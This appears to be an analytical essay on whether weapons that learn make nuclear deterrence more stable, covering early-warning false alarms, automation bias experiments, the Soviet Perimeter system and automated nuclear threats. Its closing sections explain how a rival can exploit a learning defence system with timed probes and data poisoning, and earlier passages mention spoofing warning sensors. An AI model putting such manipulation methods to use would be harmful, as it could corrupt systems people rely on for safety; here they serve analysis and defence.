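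Support for the remaining two premises is thinner. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI might help to verify treaties. But using a model to count missile silos in satellite images does not show what another country's drones have learned. As for a careless rival, Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, argues that new technology in the hands of the United States and its allies will probably reinforce stability. That conclusion depends on who holds the technology and does not require either the rival or the United States to be careful, so it does not support the idea that responsible learning produces the benefit.

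### Two conclusions

These premises can support two conclusions. The modest one is that deterrence is more stable when both sides' weapons learn responsibly, which requires only the first six premises, applied to both sides. The strong one is that responsible learning by one side is enough to make deterrence more stable, even if the other side's systems drift, which also requires the seventh premise.

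The choice between these two conclusions affects policy. If the benefit depends on care from both sides, a government should seek some understanding with its rival before it relies on learning weapons. If one side's care is enough, the government can go ahead alone. That makes the stronger conclusion more tempting, but it has less evidence behind it.

Johnson's account would rule out this argument. He says better intelligence from AI could stabilise relations between nuclear powers only if they all had equal access to it, shared confidence in its accuracy and had benign intentions. Even two governments that tested their software with great care would seldom meet those conditions. But the conditions look too strict. McNamara welcomed invulnerable Soviet forces without assuming that Soviet intentions were benign, and Schelling thought a state might gain by paying for its enemy's warning system.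 One-sided steps can reduce the fear of attack, but it is much less clear that fielding weapons that learn would do so.

Both conclusions also leave the baseline for comparison unspecified. Responsible learning should easily be more stable than learning without limits, and it may be more stable than frozen software, which can also drift. The comparison with a world without autonomous weapons is harder. Evidence that retraining reduces these weapons' errors would not settle it, because a world without the weapons would have no such errors.

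### Which failures are fatal

An argument with seven premises looks fragile. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the rest, all seven would hold only about 21 per cent of the time (0.8⁷). But the modest conclusion does not need every premise to hold. Fewer errors, more credible threats and stronger conventional defences are separate benefits, and any one of them could improve stability as long as the weapons neither escalate encounters nor endanger the rival's second strike. On the same assumptions, the chance that both of those dangers are absent and at least one of the benefits is real is

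0.8² × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 0.63.

The 80 per cent figure is invented, and the premises are not really independent, since one bad update could both cause errors and provoke escalation. The calculation also leaves out whether the rival can see any of this. It shows only that the argument can still hold without one of the claimed benefits.

Stability is no worse if retraining leaves the error rate where it was, or if the weapons fail to make conventional attack harder. But retraining would create a new danger if it taught an air-defence system to fire at airliners, and weapons that make conventional attack easier may lead to regional wars that could turn nuclear.

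The argument fails if learning weapons threaten the rival's second strike, even if all their benefits are real. Suppose a state fields such weapons, and in a crisis its rival sees a 40 per cent chance of being attacked, 20 per cent by accident and 20 per cent by deliberate decision. If the rival would lose 90 by striking first and 100 by absorbing the first blow, its pre-emption threshold is 90 per cent (90/100), so it waits. Careful learning halves the chance of an accident, which lowers the total to 30 per cent. Now suppose the same weapons can also find the rival's missiles. Absorbing the first blow becomes worse for the rival, because it would lose its means of retaliation. If that loss rises to 150, the threshold falls to 60 per cent (90/150). The rival also has more reason to expect a deliberate attack, since one would now succeed. If it raises its estimate of that chance from 20 to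 60 per cent, the total, including the 10 per cent chance of an accident, is 70 per cent. This exceeds the threshold, so the rival strikes first even though the weapons make fewer mistakes than before.

Escalation between machines can be just as serious, depending on how far it spreads. If two sea drones ram each other and stop there, governments have time to talk. But making individual weapons more accurate hardly matters if a clash spreads through both fleets before anyone can intervene.

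By reducing errors, responsible learning would prevent some accidental clashes even if the rival could not see that it was responsible. But the rival would then have to judge the weapons by what it feared they might learn to do. This uncertainty is most dangerous when the rival is already insecure. A state with well-hidden submarines can probably live with it, but a state with a few vulnerable missiles may not be able to, because a suspected threat to those missiles lowers its threshold for launching them as much as a real one.

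If the benefit does not survive a rival's drift, only the strong conclusion falls. The modest one never assumed a careless rival.

### How much each side accepts

Published opinion leans towards pessimism, at least about nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) used the Perplexity chatbot to search for works since 2022 on AI and nuclear weapons. Most of the several hundred results were negative. The search is a rough measure of opinion because Lin excluded the American military's views and uses in arms control, where one might expect more optimism. Opinion is also less sharply divided than the count implies. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, many experts who warn of instability accept that AI could be stabilising in some contexts.

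Cox and Williams (2021) argue in *The Unavoidable Technology* that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. They see uses for it in early warning, in finding weak points in command systems and in verifying arms control agreements. Early warning is the strongest of these uses. Schwartz and Horowitz, who place Cox and Williams among the optimists, explain that more accurate and timely detection gives leaders longer to consider a response. Chatham House also thinks the extra time could greatly reduce inadvertent escalation, in which acts that neither side meant as escalation make a conflict worse.

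This is a good reason to improve warning systems, but it applies only partly to weapons. An officer who receives a doubtful warning can check it against another sensor, but nobody can recall a shot a drone has fired. Warning systems also do not have to deal with opposing machines at close range. Cox and Williams's argument therefore mainly supports the claim that learning reduces errors, and barely addresses the claims about encounters and careless rivals.

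Johnson makes a more fundamental objection, arguing that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply. Deterrence, he says, requires both sides to be rational enough for threats to influence them. Each must recognise the other's ability and will to act, and threats and reassurances must get through. Machines interfere with this exchange. A system designed to seek tactical advantage may mistake a show of resolve meant to avoid an attack for the start of one. It may also send signals that its own commanders never intended. When both sides use such systems, each machine has to interpret the other machine as well as the people behind it. Johnson adds that the several nuclear powers that now exist are each likely to respond to the technology differently.

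Johnson is persuasive about signals. People who make threats usually know what they mean by them, but a learned model may have no comparable intention for the other side to discover. His demand for new theory is too broad, though. The older theory predicts most of the dangers he lists, such as exposed submarines and pressure to strike first. He also expects people to go on making strategic decisions for the foreseeable future, so there would still be people for threats to deter. Schelling's model also accounts for faulty machines, since a badly behaved weapon raises the chance of an unwarranted attack. But the model does not explain how that chance changes when two learning systems react to each other, and Johnson is right that this requires new theory.

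He also concedes more than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that AI might help commanders avoid groupthink or abandon a failing plan despite having invested in it, and that uncertainty about what a rival's AI can do might make leaders more cautious. He describes the whole debate as largely speculative.

Horowitz starts from that uncertainty. He thinks there are good logical arguments on both sides and no empirical evidence to decide between them. In his view, the most important factor is how confident states are in their second-strike forces. States that fear losing those forces may risk using unreliable automation, which more confident states have little reason to accept. He suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States. He also expects autocrats who distrust their own soldiers to be drawn to machines. The effect also depends on whether people's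 trust in the technology matches its actual quality.

If Horowitz is right, states that already feel secure are the most able to learn responsibly, while states with the most fragile deterrents are the most likely to cut corners. The strong conclusion would then be hardest to defend for the rivals against which it matters most. However, he presents the link between insecurity and automation as a question for future evidence, and an insecure state might also respond by building more submarines.

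Others would prohibit autonomous weapons altogether, mainly on the moral ground that a machine should not decide to kill a person. That objection would stand even if all seven premises were true. Learning adds a practical reason, because rules that allow it within limits work only while governments keep to those limits, and wars give them strong reasons not to. A complete ban would leave less room for reinterpretation, but it would still need checking, and Horowitz points out that other states cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. An inspector might find it as hard to confirm that a drone is never autonomous as to confirm that it learns responsibly.

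Restrictions that cover only nuclear weapons have broader support. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns of a more dangerous era without new restraints. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the American military to use AI to study how conflicts escalate, but thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. Disagreement is sharper over conventional weapons, which are also the most likely to learn.

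## Fewer errors, and how far people trust the machine

Learning can make software more accurate without making the force that uses it safer, because people usually decide how to respond to its output. They may ignore a correct warning or act on a false one. The premise that learning reduces dangerous errors therefore has to hold for the machine and its operators together.

### Better recognition and more time

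Much of the hope rests on early warning, where recognising a launch sooner would give leaders more time to decide. Horowitz argues that this time matters more as missiles get faster. It also allows other evidence to arrive. A satellite can detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, but ground radar cannot confirm the missile until it rises above the horizon.

Software that learns to recognise sunlight on clouds or a research rocket could also prevent some false warnings. It wouldn't have to be perfect to improve on people, who also make fatal mistakes when they are tired or badly trained.

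Weapons in daily use have plenty of real cases to learn from. Ukraine's archive of combat footage lets developers check a model for errors and retrain it. Nobody has comparable data on nuclear attacks, and Horowitz points out that developers would therefore have to train a warning system on simulated ones. Such a system learns what its makers think an attack looks like, and a rival may plan one that looks different. A rival or a third party could also hack the system or feed it false signals to hide a real attack or fake one.

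The shortage of data makes it harder to estimate how often a model would miss an attack than how often it would raise a false alarm. Warning sensors have produced decades of recordings with no attack in them, so developers with access to these can count how often a new model would have raised a false alarm. But the recordings contain only the unusual natural events that have already occurred.

### The false alarm of September 1983

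Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that an American missile was on its way. The duty officer was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled a howling siren, the word "launch" on a red screen and a message that the reliability of the alert was "highest". The system then reported four more launches. Petrov reported a malfunction, and no missile arrived. A rare alignment between sunlight on high clouds and the satellites' orbits had caused the false alarm.

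Petrov told a reporter that he had been "only 50/50", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). His reasons for doubting the alarm came mostly from outside the computer. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The five reports came from the same satellite system and had the same cause, so together they were little stronger as evidence than a single report.

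If Petrov had passed the warning on, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. But they would have done so at a very tense time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

The Soviet system did not use machine learning. Horowitz worries that a more impressive system would give a future officer in Petrov's position less reason to doubt it, or lead a government to think it needs fewer watch officers.

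### How much an alarm should count

Suppose a warning system checks for an attack every minute, and the chance that one is under way at any check is 1 in 10 million. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every million checks made when no attack is under way. Over 10 billion checks, there would be 1,000 attacks. The table compares this system with one that gives a tenth as many false alarms.

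| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate per check | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| Attacks detected | 990 | 990 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 9% | about 50% |
| Average time between false alarms | 1.9 years | 19 years |

With the original system, 990 of about 10,990 alarms, or 9 per cent, are real. Attacks are so rare that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. If the number of false alarms falls tenfold, about half of all alarms are real.

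The number of false warnings that reach a country's leaders also depends on the operators. Suppose the operators of the original system know its faults and stop 95 per cent of false alarms. A false warning then reaches the leaders about once in 38 years. The improved system produces a tenth as many false alarms, but if operators come to trust every alarm, a false warning reaches the leaders every 19 years, twice as often as before.

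This result depends on how good the operators were to begin with, because blind trust does the most harm where human checking used to work well. If operators stopped fewer than 90 per cent of the original false alarms, the improved system would reduce false warnings even if nobody questioned it again. If they went on stopping 95 per cent, a false warning would get through only about once in 380 years.

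Even a leader who weighs every alarm correctly may be more dangerous with the improved system. A leader who could largely disarm the rival by striking first might have a pre-emption threshold of 30 per cent, meaning that they strike once the chance of attack reaches that level. After an alarm from the original system, the chance of attack is 9 per cent, so the leader waits. After an alarm from the improved system, it is 50 per cent, so the leader strikes, although half of these alarms are false. A leader who could not disarm the rival might have a threshold of 90 per cent, and would wait in both cases. Better warning is therefore safer when neither side can disarm the other.

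The assumed chance of attack is also very high, since it implies an attack about every 19 years. If attacks were ten times rarer, only 9 per cent of the improved system's alarms would be real. In a severe crisis the chance might be ten times higher than assumed, and then about half the alarms would be real even with the original system. How much weight an alarm deserves therefore depends on the political situation, which the sensors do not measure.

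A second, independent sensor can help more than a better first one. Suppose a radar also detects 99 per cent of attacks but has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, far higher than the satellites' rate. If it confirms an alarm from the original system, the chance of a real attack rises from 9 to about 99 per cent. If it detects nothing by the time the missiles should be in view, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. This is a good reason to value the time that faster recognition could provide for checking a second sensor. The calculation fails if one hacker or software fault can affect both sensors.

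### How people use a machine's advice

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz cites these accidents as examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over better evidence or one's own sound judgement. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to failures in automated tracking and identification, and also to the army's established practice, which favoured the automated settings. Crews who follow such a practice may be obeying orders more than trusting the machine.

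The rarity of real threats also affects how many alarms are false. Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, so the aircraft that Patriot crews saw were friendly. Suppose that one in 1,000 objects on the radar is a hostile missile and the rest are friendly aircraft, and that the software recognises 99 per cent of missiles but mistakes 1 per cent of friendly aircraft for them. Only about 9 per cent of the objects it labels hostile would be missiles.

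People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Laboratory studies suggest that accuracy can encourage automation bias. Horowitz quotes work by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when an aid is always highly accurate than when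 its accuracy varies. This is a problem for the optimistic argument, because responsible learning is supposed to produce consistently high accuracy.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice in a military task by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could keep or change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and the survey said it came from either an AI or a human analyst. The survey also told them whether the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

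Among people who received AI advice, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The estimate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

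The last part of that conclusion is the least secure, because changing an answer is not always a mistake. Someone who gives up a wrong answer for correct advice has used the machine well, so the fall from 25 to 16 per cent might reflect either better judgement or stubbornness. Some evidence suggests better judgement. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, the rate of accurate use of the machine's advice rose with AI background, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

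In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

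Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that some operators will take test results into account, which is encouraging for responsible learning.

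West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain their advantage over the public, but the study could not establish this. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they did so three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. No participant in either group had to identify an aircraft while fearing for their life.

Cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4 per cent of trials against 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to take good advice. But both figures are probably too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so about 524 of the cadets' easier rounds should have included it. The analysis has 516 trials, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. In those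 trials, a cadet who kept a correct answer would count as having rejected advice.

The experiment also tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they fail to act when a machine gives no warning. The second mistake matters more for autonomous weapons, because they go ahead unless a supervisor intervenes. The cadets' results provide little evidence about whether a supervisor would notice a problem in time.

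People's trust in a machine also varies with the situation. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, report on a workshop where groups played through a simulated nuclear crisis three times, with different technology in each round. Participants tended to accept the AI's output when it supported what they already thought and set it aside when it did not. The evidence is their own reflections, not measured rates. If real leaders behave this way, a government that already expects an attack will believe a false alarm and doubt a correct all-clear. Raising or lowering its overall trust in the machine would not solve this.

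### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

Horowitz describes three stages of trust in a new technology. At first, people are too enthusiastic about what the technology can do and trust it too much. Disappointment and accidents then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. Finally, with experience, people's trust comes to match how well the technology works, which Horowitz calls calibration. He considers the first stage the most dangerous for strategic stability. In the second, the main risk is that a military won't use software that could have exposed a false warning.

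He presents this as a notional model, and the experiments support only parts of it. In the nine-country survey, distrust was greatest among people with the least background in AI, and excessive trust appeared among those who knew a little more, which reverses the order of his first two stages. But the survey compared different people at one time, while his model describes how a whole community's views change over the years. The cadets' results fit his view that education helps, but they do not show anyone moving between stages. The workshop participants showed both too much and too little trust during the same exercise.

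The final stage is the most doubtful. In their earlier paper, Horowitz and Kahn expected trust in a mature technology to settle into stable overconfidence rather than calibration. The finding that people make more mistakes with consistently accurate aids supports their earlier view. Calibration also requires feedback. A drone operator may see the software succeed or fail many times a week, but a watch officer using the improved warning system described above could see one false alarm in a full career. Horowitz suggests that slightly too little trust might be useful in detecting missile attacks.

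### What an update does to trust

An operator's experience comes from using a particular version of the software. If an update changes which cases the software gets wrong, the operator may go on trusting it where it has become unreliable, or doubting it where it has improved. Each update could therefore restart Horowitz's cycle. His model does not cover updates, so this is an inference from experiments with civilians.

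Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested something close to this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They hired online workers to sort objects with the help of an AI called Marvin, which was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also get the right answer without Marvin, but earned nothing for it. Always accepting the advice earned nothing on average, so workers could profit only by learning when Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update made Marvin right 85 per cent of the time.

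Workers earned more when the update removed errors without adding new ones. If it introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right, they did worse than workers who received no update, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

Regression tests check for such new errors, and Bansal and colleagues measure them with a compatibility score, which is the percentage of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. If the old version got 800 cases right and the new one fails in 100 of them, the score is 700/800, or 87.5 per cent, and all 100 errors are in cases where people have learned from experience to trust the software. In tests on data about crime, credit and hospital deaths, ordinary retraining with more examples produced scores between 40 and 76 per cent.

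Operators might not notice that an update had happened. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to find matches for historical portraits with face-recognition software that sometimes changed between trials. Participants also judged whether the software had changed. They were right 48.87 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, even though one version returned an average of 378 possible matches and the other only 20.

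A military can at least announce each update and retrain its operators. Developers can also penalise new errors more heavily during training. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, this often improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy. Both remedies suit software released in fixed versions. They work less well for a weapon that learns in service, because its operator may never have a stable version to get used to. If such weapons learn separately, experience with one may also be a poor guide to another.

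### Strict testing

Horowitz's point that militaries want weapons that work also eases some of these worries. Militaries test their systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI has been a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. They also have good reason to train warning officers against automation bias. Anyone who proposes a scenario in which a military hands nuclear warning to software it knows is unreliable needs to explain why it would do so.

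Strict testing helps only if tests can show how a system will behave. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, warns that governments may no longer be able to assume they can adequately test the technology in their nuclear systems. It adds that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support around nuclear forces. A pledge to keep humans in control of launch decisions does not cover all of these uses. The organisation campaigns for independent safety reviews and cites no case in which testing failed, so its warning gives governments a reason to check the assumption but does not prove it false.

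Such a check could be very hard for the warning system described earlier. If ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free trials, ruling out a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million checks without a false alarm, or 57 years at one a minute. Testers could go much faster by running the software on old recordings, if they had enough from similar sensors. But if developers keep adjusting the software until it passes on the same recordings, they will learn less and less from those tests about how it would handle something new.

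Testing the software also leaves out the people who use it. The Patriot accidents happened in a military that tests its weapons extensively, and they involved how the crews normally worked as well as faulty identification. A better test would drill operators with each new version of the software, including unexpected false alarms and cases where the machine fails to warn them.

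## Keeping a threat credible when the system changes

Well-tested software and well-drilled crews make a force safer for the state that owns it, but deterrence also depends on what a rival expects that force to do. The second premise is that weapons that learn within limits keep both threats and restraint credible. Machines seem to have an advantage because a program cannot back down out of fear, but that advantage is dependable only if the program stays the same.

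### Tied hands and shared risk

Schelling offered two ways to make a nuclear threat believable against a state that can retaliate.

The first is for leaders to give up their ability to back down, which political scientists call tying hands. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window should win, as long as the other driver sees it happen, because only the other driver can then prevent the crash.

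The second is what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. A state can make such a threat by creating a risk that the crisis will get out of control, without having to convince its rival that it would choose nuclear war. Suppose the rival would lose 10 by backing down and 200 in a war. It does better to back down once resisting adds more than 5 percentage points (10/200) to the chance of war. The state making the threat runs the same risk, so the contest favours whichever side will tolerate more of it.

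That calculation depends on how much resisting adds to the rival's risk of war. If a faulty machine has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war even when the rival complies, the risk of war if it resists must exceed 10 per cent before backing down is worthwhile. A threat therefore needs to come with a credible promise of restraint, because a rival that expects to be attacked either way has little reason to comply.

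Leaders can also raise the risk by putting missiles on hair-trigger alert or by letting junior commanders launch them. But *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that someone still has to decide to fire. The irrationality of a launch would not stop a computer unless its programmers made it take that into account, so handing it the decision commits a leader more firmly. The commitment is still not complete, since people have to build the system, switch it on and leave it on.

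### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine that will answer any nuclear attack automatically. In reality, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. Its least disputed part is a set of command rockets designed to fly over the missile fields and broadcast launch orders for 20 to 50 minutes if an attack had destroyed every other communication link. Accounts differ on whether a person had to launch those rockets.

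Horowitz and colleagues describe the most common version, in which leaders would activate the system in a crisis. If its sensors then detected the light, radiation, shock or pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it would check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time of between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. In a KPBS radio account (2009), the decision likewise falls to "some junior official".

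In interviews collected in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), two insiders disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had adopted an automatic launch system. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in December 1992 that a system in place would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, although it was switched on only in a crisis. Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that the head of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Both interview records are summaries written from notes.

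*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book on Russia's arsenal, supports Surikov. It describes an early plan for automatic launch, which the planners dropped partly because they might not have been able to stop the program once it was running. A command centre could still retaliate without a direct order from the supreme commander, but only if it had lost contact with him, sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on national territory and he had given authority in advance. The chapter says that almost no information about the command system is public, but its account fits both Surikov's story and the presence of officers in the bunker, so a semi-automatic system seems the most likely.

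The Soviets did not tell the Americans about Perimeter, which is odd if its purpose was to frighten them. Horowitz and colleagues report that, according to former Soviet officers, it was meant to calm Soviet leaders. If leaders received an ambiguous warning, they could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. Waiting would then seem less risky, and their pre-emption threshold would rise.

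The United States had a similar arrangement that relied more on people. According to Blair (1993), American commanders traditionally had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. In both countries, a few simple conditions fixed beforehand determined when authority would pass to someone else, and neither arrangement needed a machine that learned.

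### Proposals for an American dead hand

The American strategists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that new weapons leave the president too little time to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine's missile about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might allow only six. They suggest that the president could choose responses in advance and leave an AI system to detect an attack, then select and direct the appropriate response. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarises the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button.

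Five years later they proposed a more limited role for the AI in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024). A newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match an incoming attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response chosen for it. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, which is a clear case of tying hands.

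In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) doubts that warning time has shrunk much, because Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than a traditional missile over long distances and submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. He also expects that an adversary would flood American sensors with misleading data before a crisis, and that fighting would destroy some of the sensors and communication links. A computer would then have to work out whether a missing signal meant an attack or a broken cable. He asks how a computer tolerant enough to ignore such gaps would improve on the people it replaces.

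O'Brien prefers mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and submarines that carry a letter of last resort, a leader's sealed orders for use if the government is destroyed. These address the fear of losing the leadership better because they protect the ability to retaliate without removing the choice of whether to do so. The United States also has missile submarines at sea, so it does not have to respond within six minutes. Automation might still make a threat more believable, and there is now some evidence on that.

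### Three experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British citizens and Members of Parliament. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, with Vladimir Putin still in power and the war in Ukraine over. In the scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, he would make the final decision to launch. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

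In the first study, the automated version also included a statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second study left out the statements about who would decide, because a real system might allow someone to override it. This omission made the test harder. Members of the public each read only one version of the threat. There were too few MPs to divide into groups, so each MP read both, in random order.

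| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 per cent either way |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | Lower, but the difference could be chance | About nine points lower with automation |
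| Expected chance of accidental use if NATO does not cross the line | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament, perhaps because any nuclear threat from Russia had already moved people most of the way towards those views.

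The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. The MPs were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, but did not think nuclear use any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, they may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. Neither explanation was tested. The nine-point difference also represents only about ten of the 117 MPs, and reading both versions may have encouraged some of them to distinguish between the two.

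In the first study, automation raised the expected chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, but it also raised the expected chance of accidental use by over 13 points if NATO did not. On average, backing down therefore reduced the expected danger no more under the automated threat than under the ordinary one. Opposition to crossing the line still rose, perhaps because people thought that backing down would end the crisis, and the danger, sooner. That reason would disappear if the machine stayed on after NATO complied.

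Participants were randomly assigned a version or read the versions in random order, so the studies can show how automation changes people's reactions to a threat they have been told is real, but not whether a government would believe the threat. Horowitz and colleagues compare a state that can't prove what its software will do to a driver who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), calls the effects of automation meaningful but modest, and adds that if automation makes threats more effective, states will be tempted to claim they have it when they don't.

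The scenario also concerns an aggressor trying to keep what it has taken, and offers little evidence on whether automation would help a defender. Defenders may need the help less, since people readily believe that a country will fight for its own territory. Most importantly for the second premise, the imaginary Russian system had one stated trigger, and participants had no reason to think it would change. The studies are therefore evidence about fixed commitments, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment with a system that learns.

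### How a rival can teach a learning system

A commitment deters because it stays in place when the state is tempted to abandon it. But a learning system changes with experience, and in a long rivalry the rival supplies much of that experience.

One example is a coastal defence system that decides whether to stop unidentified boats. Stopping a harmless boat carries a loss of 1, for wasted effort and diplomatic protest. Letting an attacker through carries a loss of 20, and stopping an attacker carries none. As in the earlier air-defence model, the two losses set a threshold: the system should let a boat pass only if the chance that it will attack is below 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The system estimates this chance from its records, which begin with one attack in ten boats.

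A rival that knows this sends 12 harmless boats. The record is now one attack in 22 boats, so the system lets the next boat pass, and that boat attacks. The record rises to two in 23 and the system becomes strict again. After 20 more harmless boats, the record falls to two in 43, the system lets the next boat pass, and the rival attacks again. It can repeat this cycle of 20 harmless boats and one attack indefinitely.

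In each cycle, the defender loses 20 by stopping harmless boats and 20 by letting the attack through, for a total of 40. A system that stopped every boat would have lost only 20, and so would one that never stopped any. The learning system loses twice as much as either, even though every decision it made was correct according to its records.

One remedy is to make some decisions at random, so that the rival can't tell when the system has relaxed. Game theorists have designed learning methods that randomise in this way. Whatever the opponent does, these methods do almost as well, over a long enough period, as the best fixed rule would have done against the same moves. In this example, such a method would bring losses back to roughly 20 a cycle.

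Deterrence is meant to change the opponent's moves. If the system had always stopped every boat, the rival would have gained nothing by attacking and might have given up. Attacks deterred by a firm rule never appear in the system's records, so a system that learns only from its records will undervalue firmness. In many games, a player gains an advantage by committing to a policy first and making the other side adapt. A learning system can give its rival that advantage, because the rival can stick to a plan while the system adapts.

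The rival needs patience and a fair idea of how the system learns, and must supply a large share of the data. If the records began with 1,000 attacks in 10,000 boats, the rival would need just over 11,000 harmless boats to make the system relax its response, compared with 12 before. Giving old evidence this much weight makes the system harder to manipulate but slower to detect a change in the rival's tactics.

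Altering the records would be easier still. This is a form of data poisoning, which means manipulating the data a system learns from so that it learns the wrong thing. Twelve false entries would have the same effect on the coastal system as 12 real boats. Engineers can defend against false entries by restricting who can add records and by checking them against other sources. Those checks don't help with real probes, because the records accurately describe real, harmless boats.

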